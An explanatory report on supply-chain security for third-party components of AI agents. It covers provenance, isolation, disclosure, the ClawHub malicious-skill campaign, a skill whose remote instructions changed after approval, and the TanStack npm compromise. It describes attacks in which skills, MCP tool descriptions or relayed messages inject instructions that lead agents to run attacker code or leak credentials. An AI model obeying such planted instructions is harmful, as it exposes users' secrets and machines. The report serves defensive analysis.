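# Provenance tracking, isolation by default and vulnerability disclosure for third-party components of AI agents

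## How AI agents are built from third-party components, and three proposed safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. Few developers write a whole agent themselves. They rent or download the model, install software packages from public catalogues, and add instructions and tools published by others. Each separately published part that an agent system loads or calls is a component, and a public catalogue of components is a registry. The best-known registries are npm, for JavaScript packages, and PyPI, for Python. The components come from different providers who update them on their own schedules, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out, so a compromise at one provider can affect the behaviour of an agent that somebody else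 runs. Ordinary software has had this problem for many years, and three of its familiar remedies now recur in proposals for agents: provenance tracking, isolation by default and coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### An example with two agents

In a hypothetical example, an employee of a company that runs a web shop asks a planning agent to get a faulty checkout page fixed. The planning agent reads the bug report, divides the job into steps and sends a written task to a coding agent, which edits the shop's source code, runs the tests and reports back. Two or more agents that exchange messages, tasks, files or credentials form a multi-agent system. Even this small one depends on half a dozen kinds of component.

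| Component | In the example | Loaded by | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model rented from an AI company | Both agents | The AI company's servers |
| Packages | Libraries from npm and PyPI | Both agents | The shop's machine |
| Skill | Written instructions, with a script, for changing the shop's database | Coding agent | The model reads the text; the script runs on the shop's machine |
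| Plugin | An installable bundle of skills and server settings from a payments firm | Both agents | Depends on its contents |
| Local MCP server | A program that reads and writes files | Coding agent | The shop's machine |
| Remote MCP server | The bug tracker's own service | Planning agent | The tracker company's machines |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format that agents use to find and use outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. A local server runs as an ordinary process under the user's account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the protocol does not require isolation, so a local server has none unless the agent software supplies it. A remote server cannot open files on the user's disk by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends and returns text that the model will read.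 Its operator can also change its tools without the user installing anything.

### How a skill differs from a package

A package is code that other code calls, while a skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent uses to learn a task. A skill usually contains a main text file named SKILL.md and optional directories for scripts, further documentation, and assets such as templates (Red Hat, 2026). The scripts may have their own dependencies, so one skill can bring in several ordinary packages.

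The security company Evoke Security describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a skill. Claude picks the skill from a short description, reads SKILL.md into its context window (the text the model is working from), opens any files the instructions refer to, runs any scripts, and carries out the task. The skill author's words therefore go directly into the text Claude uses to decide what to do.

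*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agentic skills, defines a skill more formally as a tuple *S = (C, π, T, R)*. The applicability condition *C* takes the agent's current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits the situation and 0 otherwise. The policy *π* takes the observation and the history so far and gives the next action or calls another skill. *T* determines when the skill has finished, and *R* is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, parameters and return values. A simple tool such as a web search has a fixed interface and makes no decisions of its own.

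Two of the four parts matter a good deal for security. In practice, *C* often depends on the description that the skill's author wrote, so an overly broad description causes the skill to be loaded for unrelated tasks. *π* may be plain prose, which malware scanners largely miss because they are designed to recognise harmful code.

Badlani and Bansal (2026), security practitioners at two software companies, argue in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* that a malicious library has the access of the program that contains it, while a skill runs inside an agent that already has access to the user's email, calendar and files. This is partly a difference of degree, since a package on a developer's laptop can usually read that developer's files too. But the package needs harmful code to do so, whereas a skill may need only a sentence asking the agent to use a tool it legitimately has. Anthropic's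 documentation, quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, recommends using skills "only from trusted sources" largely for this reason.

### Four ways a component goes wrong

Some components are malicious from their first version. An attacker publishes one, often under a name close to that of a popular component, and waits for people to install it. In early 2026, ClawHub, a registry open to any publisher, hosted hundreds of such skills. Attackers can also deceive the agent itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP tools that imitate the name and description of a legitimate tool, with wording chosen to make the agent select them instead.

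In a hijack, the component is sound and its owner is honest, but an outsider gains the power to publish in the owner's place. Badlani and Bansal describe a case from February and March 2026 in which an attacker exploited a misconfigured automation workflow at Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. The attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's build-pipeline action to code that steals credentials. Tags are movable labels, so a pipeline that used the same version tag as the day before received different code. LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to language models, ran the malicious action in its own build pipeline. The compromise spread to LiteLLM, so a team could be affected without having chosen to install Trivy.

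A component's own publisher can also make it malicious after it has gained users. With MCP servers, this is commonly called a "rug pull". The agent connects to a server it has reason to trust, and the server's tools later change without the agent detecting it. A skill's publisher can do the same without changing the skill's files. In June 2026, according to Badlani and Bansal, a security firm built a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, then fetched its payload from an outside link whose content the firm could change at any time. The skill reportedly reached about 26,000 agents, a figure Badlani and Bansal repeat without checking. Comparing the skill's files with the reviewed copy would have shown no difference.

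In the remaining case, an honest author makes a mistake that somebody else can exploit. The file server in the example has a real counterpart in Anthropic's filesystem MCP server, where researchers found two flaws that let an agent break out of the area meant to confine it. Each flaw has a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and advisories use to refer to a known vulnerability. It is hard to say how common such flaws are. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites an analysis of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, but that percentage alone does not distinguish accidental vulnerabilities from deliberate ones.

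A flawed component should be reported to its author, but a malicious one has to be reported to the registry or the users instead. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) makes a related distinction between skills that attackers poison before publication and skills that an update silently modifies. Inspection at installation can catch the first kind, but the second may look clean at that point.

### What changes with several agents

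Both agents in the example load the payments firm's plugin. If the plugin is compromised, both agents are too, and so may be the agents of the firm's other customers. Jiang and colleagues note that one compromised skill in a shared repository affects all the agents that use it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further, saying that a single MCP server with poisoned tool definitions compromises every agent that connects to it. That is best read as a worst case, because the poisoned text reaches every agent but the harm depends on whether the model follows it and on what the agent has permission to do.

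The other change concerns messages. Suppose an attacker writes a bug report containing hidden instructions. The planning agent reads the report through the remote MCP server and copies part of it into the task for the coding agent. The coding agent has no connection to the bug tracker, but it receives the attacker's words from the planning agent, whose instructions it normally follows. It also holds permissions that the planning agent may lack.

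Laboratory work suggests that this can happen, though not every time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Peigné and colleagues (2025) with seven cooperating agents in a simulated chemical research facility, where one compromised agent tried to spread malicious prompts that could lead to an explosion. With no defence, the system avoided the explosion in 76.7% of cases. Giving each agent a false memory of safely refusing such a prompt raised this to 83.3%, and a false memory of also warning the other agents raised it to 90.0%. The agents' willingness to accept harmless but unusual requests stayed at about 87% with or without these defences.

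Unintentional errors can spread the same way. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe one agent that extracts the wrong customer number and a second that accepts it as valid. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had a specialist review it, so the list provides plausible scenarios more than evidence of how often they occur.

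### The three safeguards

Provenance answers the question "where did this come from?" It is a verifiable record of a component's publisher, its source, and how the publisher built and changed it. Several tools contribute to it:

- An attestation is a signed statement about a file, for example that a named build process produced it from a particular state of the source code.
- Pinning fixes a component to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
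- A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AIBOM does the same for an AI system and can include its models and datasets.

If a pipeline had pinned Trivy's action by its hash, the moved tags would not have changed what it ran. Provenance tracking offers much less protection against an author who was hostile from the start, because a valid signature then shows only which account the attacker used. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that signatures and logs for data can likewise establish lineage without confirming that the content was truthful at its origin. They also note a difficulty specific to agents, which constantly summarise and merge what they receive, so the origin of any given sentence in a task may be partly lost.

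Under isolation by default, a component starts with no access to files, the network, credentials or other agents, and gets only what somebody expressly grants. If the database skill's script were given only the shop's source folder and a test database, it could not read the passwords in the employee's browser, even if it were hostile. Isolation helps however the component went wrong, because it does not depend on anyone having recognised the problem.

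Written skills are harder to isolate than code. Jiang and colleagues observe that a written skill's execution environment is the model's context window, and that prompt injection (text that redirects a model from its task) shows this boundary is not secure. They propose four levels of trust. At the first, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can also read the instructions. At the third, it can carry out actions with approval or in a sandbox, and at the fourth, it can act without approval for each step. Untrusted skills would start at the first level and rise only after a check of their provenance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the second level offers little protection unless the software blocks tool use at that level, because the instructions can lead the agent to act through its normal decision loop.

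Coordinated vulnerability disclosure determines who learns of a flaw and in what order. The finder reports it privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it by an agreed time. If a researcher finds a flaw in the shop's file server, the maintainer is told first and prepares a fix. The public notice then includes a CVE identifier, which the shop can check against its bill of materials if it has one.

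Pinning can delay the fixes that follow disclosure, because the hash that blocks a poisoned update also blocks a repair until someone changes the pin. Disclosure also depends on maintainers having time to respond, which has become less certain. In March 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that had paid open-source researchers more than $1.5 million since 2013. According to Badlani and Bansal, it did so because researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

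### Who has proposed them for agents

None of the three safeguards originated with AI. Badlani and Bansal trace how slowly npm acquired its controls. It introduced optional two-factor authentication for publishers in 2017, seven years after launch, required it for the top packages in 2022, and made provenance attestations generally available in October 2023. Badlani and Bansal criticize agent registries for opening without these controls even though the designs already existed.

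*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is an early source for these proposals in systems of several agents. It names software bills of materials and lineage tracking as aids to transparency, and suggests that protocols for agent interaction could support containment and isolation in safety-critical domains. It also recommends that companies and AI safety institutes share intelligence about vulnerabilities and coordinate their response to incidents. It recommends documenting dependencies across the whole ecosystem, because shared tools make systems more likely to fail together. These suggestions are brief parts of a much wider survey of risks, and the report does not specify who would keep the records or set the limits. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* repeats the passage on bills of materials almost word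 for word and shares several authors with the report, so it adds little independent support.

Jiang and colleagues are more specific about skills. They recommend that authors sign each package, that someone maintain and audit a graph of its dependencies, that operators monitor running skills for odd behaviour, and that users pin versions instead of automatically using the latest one.

The security industry reached a similar list through OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared on 9 December 2025 and includes an entry on supply chains, ASI04. According to the security firm Zealynx, the entry's main example is a September 2025 attack in which an MCP server impersonated the email service Postmark. Aikido, another security company, summarises the remedies as signed manifests, curated registries, pinning, sandboxing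 and a way to shut off compromised components. The entry covers tools, models and other agents. It stresses that agents may fetch components while they run, so an inventory made at installation can be out of date by the first task.

Disclosure gets the least attention in these proposals. Hammond and colleagues suggest that companies share intelligence, which is a looser arrangement than a private report with a publication date. Neither the skill survey's four recommendations nor Aikido's summary of the OWASP remedies includes a way to report flaws.

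## ClawHub: a skill registry open to any publisher

ClawHub is the skill registry of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and messages. Koi Security (2026) counted 2,857 skills there at the start of February 2026 and more than 10,700 by 16 February. In March, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) copied the whole registry for their study *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, and found 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors.

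Anyone can publish on ClawHub with a GitHub account that is at least a week old. Signed-in users can report a skill, and the registry hides it automatically after more than three separate reports. OpenClaw began scanning every upload for malware only in February 2026, so the earliest skills reached users without that check.

### The malicious skills of early 2026

Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills, with an OpenClaw agent doing part of the work and a human researcher validating each finding. It reported 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A typical ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation with a "prerequisites" section that told the user to first install another program, which was malware. On a Mac, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Its makers rent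 it out for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers chose subjects that people search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool.

The other six skills worked differently. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, along with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's private configuration file to an outside address. A weather tool has no reason to read that file, so isolation by default would have stopped the theft. Isolation would have protected ClawHavoc's victims less, because they often ran the installer themselves, outside any sandbox around the agent.

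Koi sells protection against such attacks and advertised its own skill checker in the same report, but other companies also found many malicious skills. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, found hundreds with malicious characteristics among the first 3,016 skills it analysed, a count that included insecure coding as well as clear malice. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports that the security company Antiy later counted 1,184. Because these counts come from different dates and use different definitions, the total is better described as hundreds, later perhaps over a thousand, than by an exact figure.

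The malicious share of the registry is even less certain. Koi first counted 341 malicious skills, 12% of the registry. On 16 February it updated the count to 824, about 8% of a registry nearly four times as large. Bitdefender found about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks to be malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. One campaign accounts for nearly all of Koi's original 341, so these percentages don't measure the number of attackers.

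### What the registry changed

According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February 2026. As OpenClaw describes the process, ClawHub packs each new skill into an archive with the publisher's details and version history, computes a hash of the archive and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis, ClawHub uploads the archive, and a language model reads it, starting with SKILL.md, and summarises what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to those judged suspicious and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It also re-scans every active skill daily.

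OpenClaw immediately acknowledged that this scanning can miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. The registry has since given VirusTotal a supporting role. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an internal system, ClawScan, that analyzes a skill's instructions, declared permissions and files along with other scanners' results. Each release then gets a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. OpenClaw defines Pass as having no visible issues above low risk, and advises users to still use their own judgement.

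Reports of malicious skills and reports of unintentional flaws now go to different recipients. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users report malicious or misleading listings to ClawHub, which can hide or revoke a listing and ban its publisher. OpenClaw's *Security* directs anyone who finds a vulnerability in a third-party skill to the skill's publisher or source repository. This makes sense for a single flaw, because ClawHub does not maintain or patch that code, but it works less well for a researcher who finds hundreds. Users also remain uninformed if a publisher never answers. Li and colleagues reported their confirmed vulnerabilities to the registry's operators and recommend that registries publish advisories for vulnerable skills that remain listed.

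### Searching 48,682 skills for honest mistakes

Li and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit a well-meant skill that a user has installed, and they excluded malicious skills. The attacker controls only something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker plants text there, hoping the agent will pass it to the skill, which will then run it as code.

Their definition of a flaw comes from taint analysis, a method for following untrusted data through a program. It uses a triple *τ = (S, K, N)*. *S* is the set of sources, where the agent's input enters the skill. *K* is the set of sinks, which are operations such as running a system command. *N* is the set of sanitizers, which are checks that make the input safe. A skill has a flaw if data can flow from a source to a sink without passing a sanitizer.

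An attack on the skill requires more than such a flow, because the agent decides what to pass on. Let *c* be the attacker's content and *A(c)* the command that agent *A* builds after reading it. The agent exploits the skill if, for some *c*, running *A(c)* executes the attacker's code. This can happen at a sink inside the skill, or in the agent's shell (the program that interprets its commands) before the skill starts.

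The study began with an automatic screen of every skill for dependencies with known CVEs, dangerous paths in the skill's own code, risky installation instructions, and credentials that a skill prints into its output, where the agent's model can read them. One author then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by the four main detectors, while a second independently labelled samples. The work took about two person-months. The two authors agreed closely on dependencies, with a kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). Kappa was only 0.62 on code flaws, mainly because they could not always tell whether the agent or the person operating it would set a particular value.

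### From an alert to a reachable flaw

Only 3,188 skills came with a usable dependency file, and the scanner found exact dependency versions for 3,128 of them. Li and colleagues report that 49.6% of those 3,128 skills depend on a version with a known CVE. The following table shows how many of the vulnerabilities an agent could trigger.

| Stage | Skills | Per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dependencies resolve to exact versions | 3,128 | 100 |
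| At least one dependency has a known CVE | 1,555 | about 50 |
| The skill uses the vulnerable package when it runs | 627 | about 20 |
| Agent input can reach the vulnerable function | 47 | about 1.5 |

About 50% of such skills raise an alert, but only 1.5% contain a vulnerability the agent can reach, or 3.0% of those that raise an alert. Many listed packages are used only for development or testing, and many skills never load the packages they list. Most of the 47 reachable cases are mild. Only five involve the kinds of flaw most relevant to agents, such as remote code execution, and several of the others can only crash the skill or make it hang.

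A bill of materials that listed every version correctly would still have produced all 1,555 alerts, and a maintainer following them would have looked at the wrong skills most of the time. Li and colleagues therefore want registries to discard alerts for packages a skill never uses and to prioritize flaws in the skill's own code.

The alerts do show poor maintenance. Among the 1,555 affected skills, 78.3% had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the author published the skill. The median delay was 676 days, and a fixed version was nearly always available. By contrast, earlier research on npm found that 93% of vulnerabilities entered a package's dependencies before anyone had disclosed them.

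Two details weaken the comparison with npm. When an author names a package without an exact version, the scanner has to choose one, which may not be the version a user would get. Counting only the exact versions that authors specified lowers the share from 78.3% to 57.1%. The data also contains a lot of copying. Lists that five authors published of everything installed on their machines account for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python versions that authors specified exactly.

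Six months later, Li and colleagues checked the affected skills that remained listed. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency for only 1.7% of the advisories, although 55% of the affected skills had received a new version in the meantime. Publishing a notice is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself, even for skills that are still maintained.

### What the sandbox and the live agent added

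The screen flagged 848 skills for dangerous paths in their own code, and manual review confirmed 315. One of them sends excerpts of an e-book to a language model, asks for a small program to find the chapters, and runs whatever code the model returns. An instruction hidden in the book could therefore become code that runs on the reader's computer. Extending the screen to two more JavaScript file types later added 32 confirmed skills.

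About 910 skills contained a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that had one in a separate installation script. The agent software does not run these scripts automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill. A scan limited to installation scripts would therefore miss most of the risk. Printed credentials were rare, with 22 confirmed cases and perhaps 125 more among the results that received only a sample check.

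Li and colleagues next ran 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, with harmless payloads and fake credentials. They exploited 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code, three of four credential leaks, and none of 14 vulnerable dependencies. They chose some cases to cover different types of flaw, so 21 of 22 is not an estimate of the success rate across the registry. Like the manual review, the tests suggest that a flaw in a skill's own code is much more likely to matter than an old package in its dependency list.

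The live test used 200 skills drawn at random from those flagged for code flaws. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and had a tool for running shell commands. Each skill got three trials with an attack payload placed in ordinary content, and three more with an added instruction to pass the payload on unchanged. The agent executed the payload for 97 of the 200 skills, or 48.5%. Because the sample included only flagged skills, this figure does not estimate the chance that an average ClawHub skill leads to an attack.

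In 95 of the 97 cases, the agent's own shell ran the payload before the skill started. The manual review found no code flaw in 56 of the 97 skills. Li and colleagues reran the 97 cases both with the shell and with a tool that starts a program directly and passes its arguments as plain text. The attack worked again in 92 cases with the shell, but in only 10 with the other tool. Those 10, or 5.0% of the original 200, all exploited confirmed flaws in the skills.

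A change to the agent software stopped most of the successful attacks without anyone repairing a skill. The change did not reduce the skills' access to files or the network, so the remaining ten still had whatever access the agent had. The choice of model limits how far the percentages apply to current agents. In a few pilot tests, the larger GPT-4o refused input that was obviously code but still passed on values that looked like normal arguments. The shell problem itself depends on how the agent builds and runs commands, so a different model may make it less likely but does not remove it.

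### Dependencies that skills do not declare

The ClawHub study could check only skills with a usable dependency file. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also looked for dependencies in the written instructions. They analysed 1,434,046 skills from a June 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, an index of skill files on GitHub. Their tool separates dependencies into packages, other skills, and outside services such as MCP servers, then follows references from one skill to the next.

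The tool scored 0.95 on F1 in a test on 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. F1 combines the share of dependencies a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The best conventional SBOM generator scored 0.25, largely because such generators do not look for skills or services. On packages alone, the best of them scored 0.58.

Across the full collection, 36.6% of skills had at least one dependency, but only 1.4% had a metadata field that could declare one. Only 20.1% stated their own version. More than half (58.7%) shared a name with at least one other skill, and nearly all of these had different contents. An advisory that identified a vulnerable skill only by name could therefore match several unrelated skills, and often could not list the affected versions.

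Skills also bring in packages through other skills. A design skill called windows-95-web-designer lists no packages, but it refers to three other skills, and following those references leads to 1,754 packages. Jia and colleagues found that 71.9% of the links they traced from skills to npm packages went through another skill. Someone who reviewed only the skill they were installing would miss these indirect links. In a multi-agent system, a planning agent and a coding agent could therefore have the same vulnerable package even if they share no skills.

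Jia and colleagues also searched for skills that security companies had reported as malicious. They found copies of one ClawHavoc skill, clawhub1, in another GitHub repository, where other skills could depend on it. Their broader searches used text patterns, and they treat the matches as signals for an audit, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

Jia and colleagues recommend that registries require a manifest listing each skill's dependencies by type, source and version. Developers would keep a lockfile, a record of the exact versions used, and package managers would offer a command that checks the whole chain for known problems. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this command should also rank problems by whether an agent can reach them. Otherwise it would produce a longer list of alerts, most of little use.

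### Why approval at publication does not last

AIR, a security company, created the harmless test skill of June 2026 that Badlani and Bansal describe. AIR named it brand-landingpage and presented it as a way to create web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a skill collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, which made the new skill appear as popular as the whole collection. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

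The skill linked to a website that at first led to Google's real documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

The figure of 26,000 agents comes from AIR alone, which says that some were on corporate accounts. AIR was preparing to launch its own managed skill marketplace, and nobody has independently confirmed the number. The weakness exists whatever the true number is. ClawHub's daily scans would not help, because the scanner would get the same unchanged files each time. A registry could ban outside instructions or require the skill to include a fixed copy of them. Either rule would make some useful skills harder to maintain, because their publishers would have to submit a new version whenever the instructions changed.

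Scanners can also be evaded, so a clean result does little to rule out a determined attacker. A language model reviewer helps only partly. When Li and colleagues tried one on the 848 code cases, it found 90.5% of the real flaws, but four in ten of the flaws it reported were not real. A version that looked at whole functions was right slightly more often but missed over a third of the flaws.

Behavioural testing runs a skill and observes what it does, so it can find problems that appear only during use. Li and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who confirmed 352 credential leaks by running skills from another registry of 17,022. Li and colleagues had confirmed only 22 through code review in a registry almost three times as large. The two registries may differ, so the gap does not measure the advantage of behavioural testing exactly. They also cite a behavioural study by Liu and colleagues,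 in which 84.2% of malicious behaviour came from SKILL.md and not from code. This is a good reason to test a skill with an agent, since running its scripts alone would leave out the instructions in that file.

But a behavioural test of AIR's skill before the website changed would have recorded a normal installation. Limits on what the agent can do would still apply after such a change. Under the trust levels that Jiang and colleagues propose, the agent would at least have had to ask the user to approve the new download if the skill still needed approval for each action, but could have run it without asking if the skill was fully trusted. Trust levels would help here only if new outside content returned a skill to a lower level, and the agent software would need a way to detect that content.

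### What identity, signing, version history and recall would have changed

Stronger checks on publishers would probably have had the most effect on ClawHavoc. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes how the attackers registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded skills in bulk. Registering requires only a GitHub account that is at least a week old, which is easy for attackers to get. If ClawHub had required publishers to be verified people or organisations, bans would have been harder to get around, and moderators could have found a publisher's other skills more easily. Reserved names could also have blocked the 29 imitations of ClawHub's own tool. Identity checks would also burden honest authors, many of whom may not want to prove who they are to share a few pages of instructions. They would have done little against AIR, a real company whose skill looked harmless when it was submitted.

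Signing would have changed less in either case. The ClawHavoc publishers could have signed their own malware, and AIR's signature would have remained valid because the submitted files never changed. Build attestations would have had the same limitation. A signature is more useful when someone alters a skill after its release or copies it elsewhere under the author's name. ClawHub's archive hashes can already identify exact copies, but they do not match a copy with even one changed word. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of which included skills from more than one author.

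Version history would have helped most with the honest mistakes. An advisory could name the affected versions, and a user could compare a new release with the old one before accepting it. Version history would not have repaired the dependencies that authors left unchanged through several releases. It would have shown nothing unusual about AIR's skill unless it included a hash of the outside instructions. Pinning a skill to one version protects against a hijacked update only if the agent software verifies that version.

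A recall would have to reach the copies already on users' machines. ClawHub can hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, but these steps protect only people who have not yet installed the skill and do not by themselves remove installed copies. Koi's checker compares installed skills with its own list of malicious ones, which shows that part of a recall is technically simple. A general system would also need an identifier that survives renaming, regular checks by the agent software, and a way to disable the skill and warn about other skills that depend on it. An organisation with several agents would need to know which of them had loaded the skill, directly or through another skill.

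The registry would also need a rule about who may order a recall. If it can disable skills remotely, a false alarm could interrupt legitimate work, and an attacker who took over that power could shut down many agents at once. One possible compromise is to disable confirmed malware automatically and let users decide whether to disable skills with accidental flaws. Disabling a skill does not retrieve passwords it has already sent out, so the recall notice would have to tell users which credentials to replace.

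## The TanStack compromise: malicious packages with valid provenance

npm has offered signed build records since 2023, but they did not stop an attacker who, on 11 May 2026, published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in about six minutes, all with valid provenance. The packages belong to TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. One of them has more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to a figure from the security company Socket in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

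### From a commit to an installed package

An npm package usually starts as source code on GitHub, the company that also owns npm. With build provenance, a release goes through these steps:

1. A maintainer merges a change into the project's main branch. This creates a commit, a saved state of the source code with its own hash.
2. The commit starts a workflow, a file of build instructions kept in the repository. GitHub's build service starts a temporary machine, runs the tests and makes the package.
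3. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, a short-lived signed message that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The format is called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
4. The workflow shows a token to Sigstore, a free public signing service for software. Sigstore checks it and issues a short-lived certificate, which the workflow uses to sign an attestation about the finished package.
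5. Sigstore enters the attestation in a public log, designed so that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry.
6. The workflow also shows a token to npm, which compares it with the repository and workflow that the maintainer has authorised to publish the package. If they match, npm issues an upload credential that expires within minutes. This arrangement is called trusted publishing.
7. A user who installs the package can check its hash and signature, and can compare the repository named in the attestation with the one they expect.

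Trusted publishing became generally available in July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. It replaces long-lived tokens, which a thief could use from anywhere until someone revoked them. Trusted publishing controls who may upload a package, and the attestation records where the package came from. Both depend on the workflow's identity, so malicious code that can get tokens inside the workflow can upload a package and get an attestation for it.

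The attestation for a malicious TanStack package records that the package file, identified by its hash, came from a run of the `release.yml` workflow on the main branch of the `TanStack/router` repository, on a GitHub-hosted machine. Sigstore's certificate shows that the signer held a genuine token from such a run. The attestation contains no assessment of the code and no claim that a maintainer approved the release.

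SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades how hard a provenance record is to falsify. Its Build track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Helps catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
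| Build L3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

These levels cover only the build. SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers how people changed the source code and whether anyone had to review the changes.

### What happened on 11 May

The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can send to an open-source project. A TanStack workflow automatically built the code in each pull request, without a maintainer's approval, to measure how the change would affect the size of its libraries. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker's code used that build to plant altered files in a cache of downloaded packages that later workflows reuse. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, so no malicious code entered the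 main branch.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the altered files from the cache. These files ran inside the build, took an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. Another harmless merge started a second run, which uploaded a second malicious version of each package.

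The attestations were therefore accurate. They identified the real run, repository, workflow and branch, and the merged source code contained nothing malicious. The attacker had changed the material inside the build machine, which the attestations did not cover.

On a machine that installed one of these versions, the malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same code. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malware could also add itself to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it ran at every launch. Removing the package would not have been enough to clean a machine whose settings had been changed this way.

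The malicious packages also show a limit of pinning. Each one listed an extra dependency at an address under TanStack's repository name, pinned to an exact commit, but that commit came from the attacker's copy of the repository. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that GitHub serves commits from every copy of a project under the original's address. The attacker therefore needed no access to TanStack's repository to place a commit at that address.

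TanStack had no alert of its own and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. The postmortem lists the time to detection as about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first upload. By 21:00 the maintainers had scanned all 295 of the project's packages to confirm which were affected. They could not withdraw most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm does not let a publisher remove a package that others depend on. People could still install those versions until npm's security team stepped in, and TanStack says that relying on npm for this adds hours of delay.

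### The spread to AI packages

The campaign later spread to more than 170 packages. Among them, Infosecurity Magazine lists version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which Python programs use to call Mistral AI's models, and version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, a library for checking model output. Both are ordinary parts of an agent system. The reports of valid attestations are about TanStack's packages and do not show whether the Mistral AI and Guardrails AI releases had them too.

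It is unclear how many people installed a malicious version. TanStack listed this as an open question and planned to ask npm. One victim was the monitoring company Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. Grafana Labs hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit.

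### Level 2 or Level 3?

StepSecurity, a security company that analysed the attack, described the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3, and several news reports repeated this. The SLSA project disagrees, explaining that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 (SLSA, 2026). At that level, a hosted service signs the record but does not have to isolate one build from another.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but its definition of Level 3 supports the correction. Level 3 requires the build service to stop builds from influencing one another, but one build poisoned a cache that another used. It also requires the service to keep signing secrets out of the build's reach, but the malware read the token from memory. A build service that met Level 3 would have blocked this route. It would not have fixed the workflow that ran strangers' code, which SLSA does not cover.

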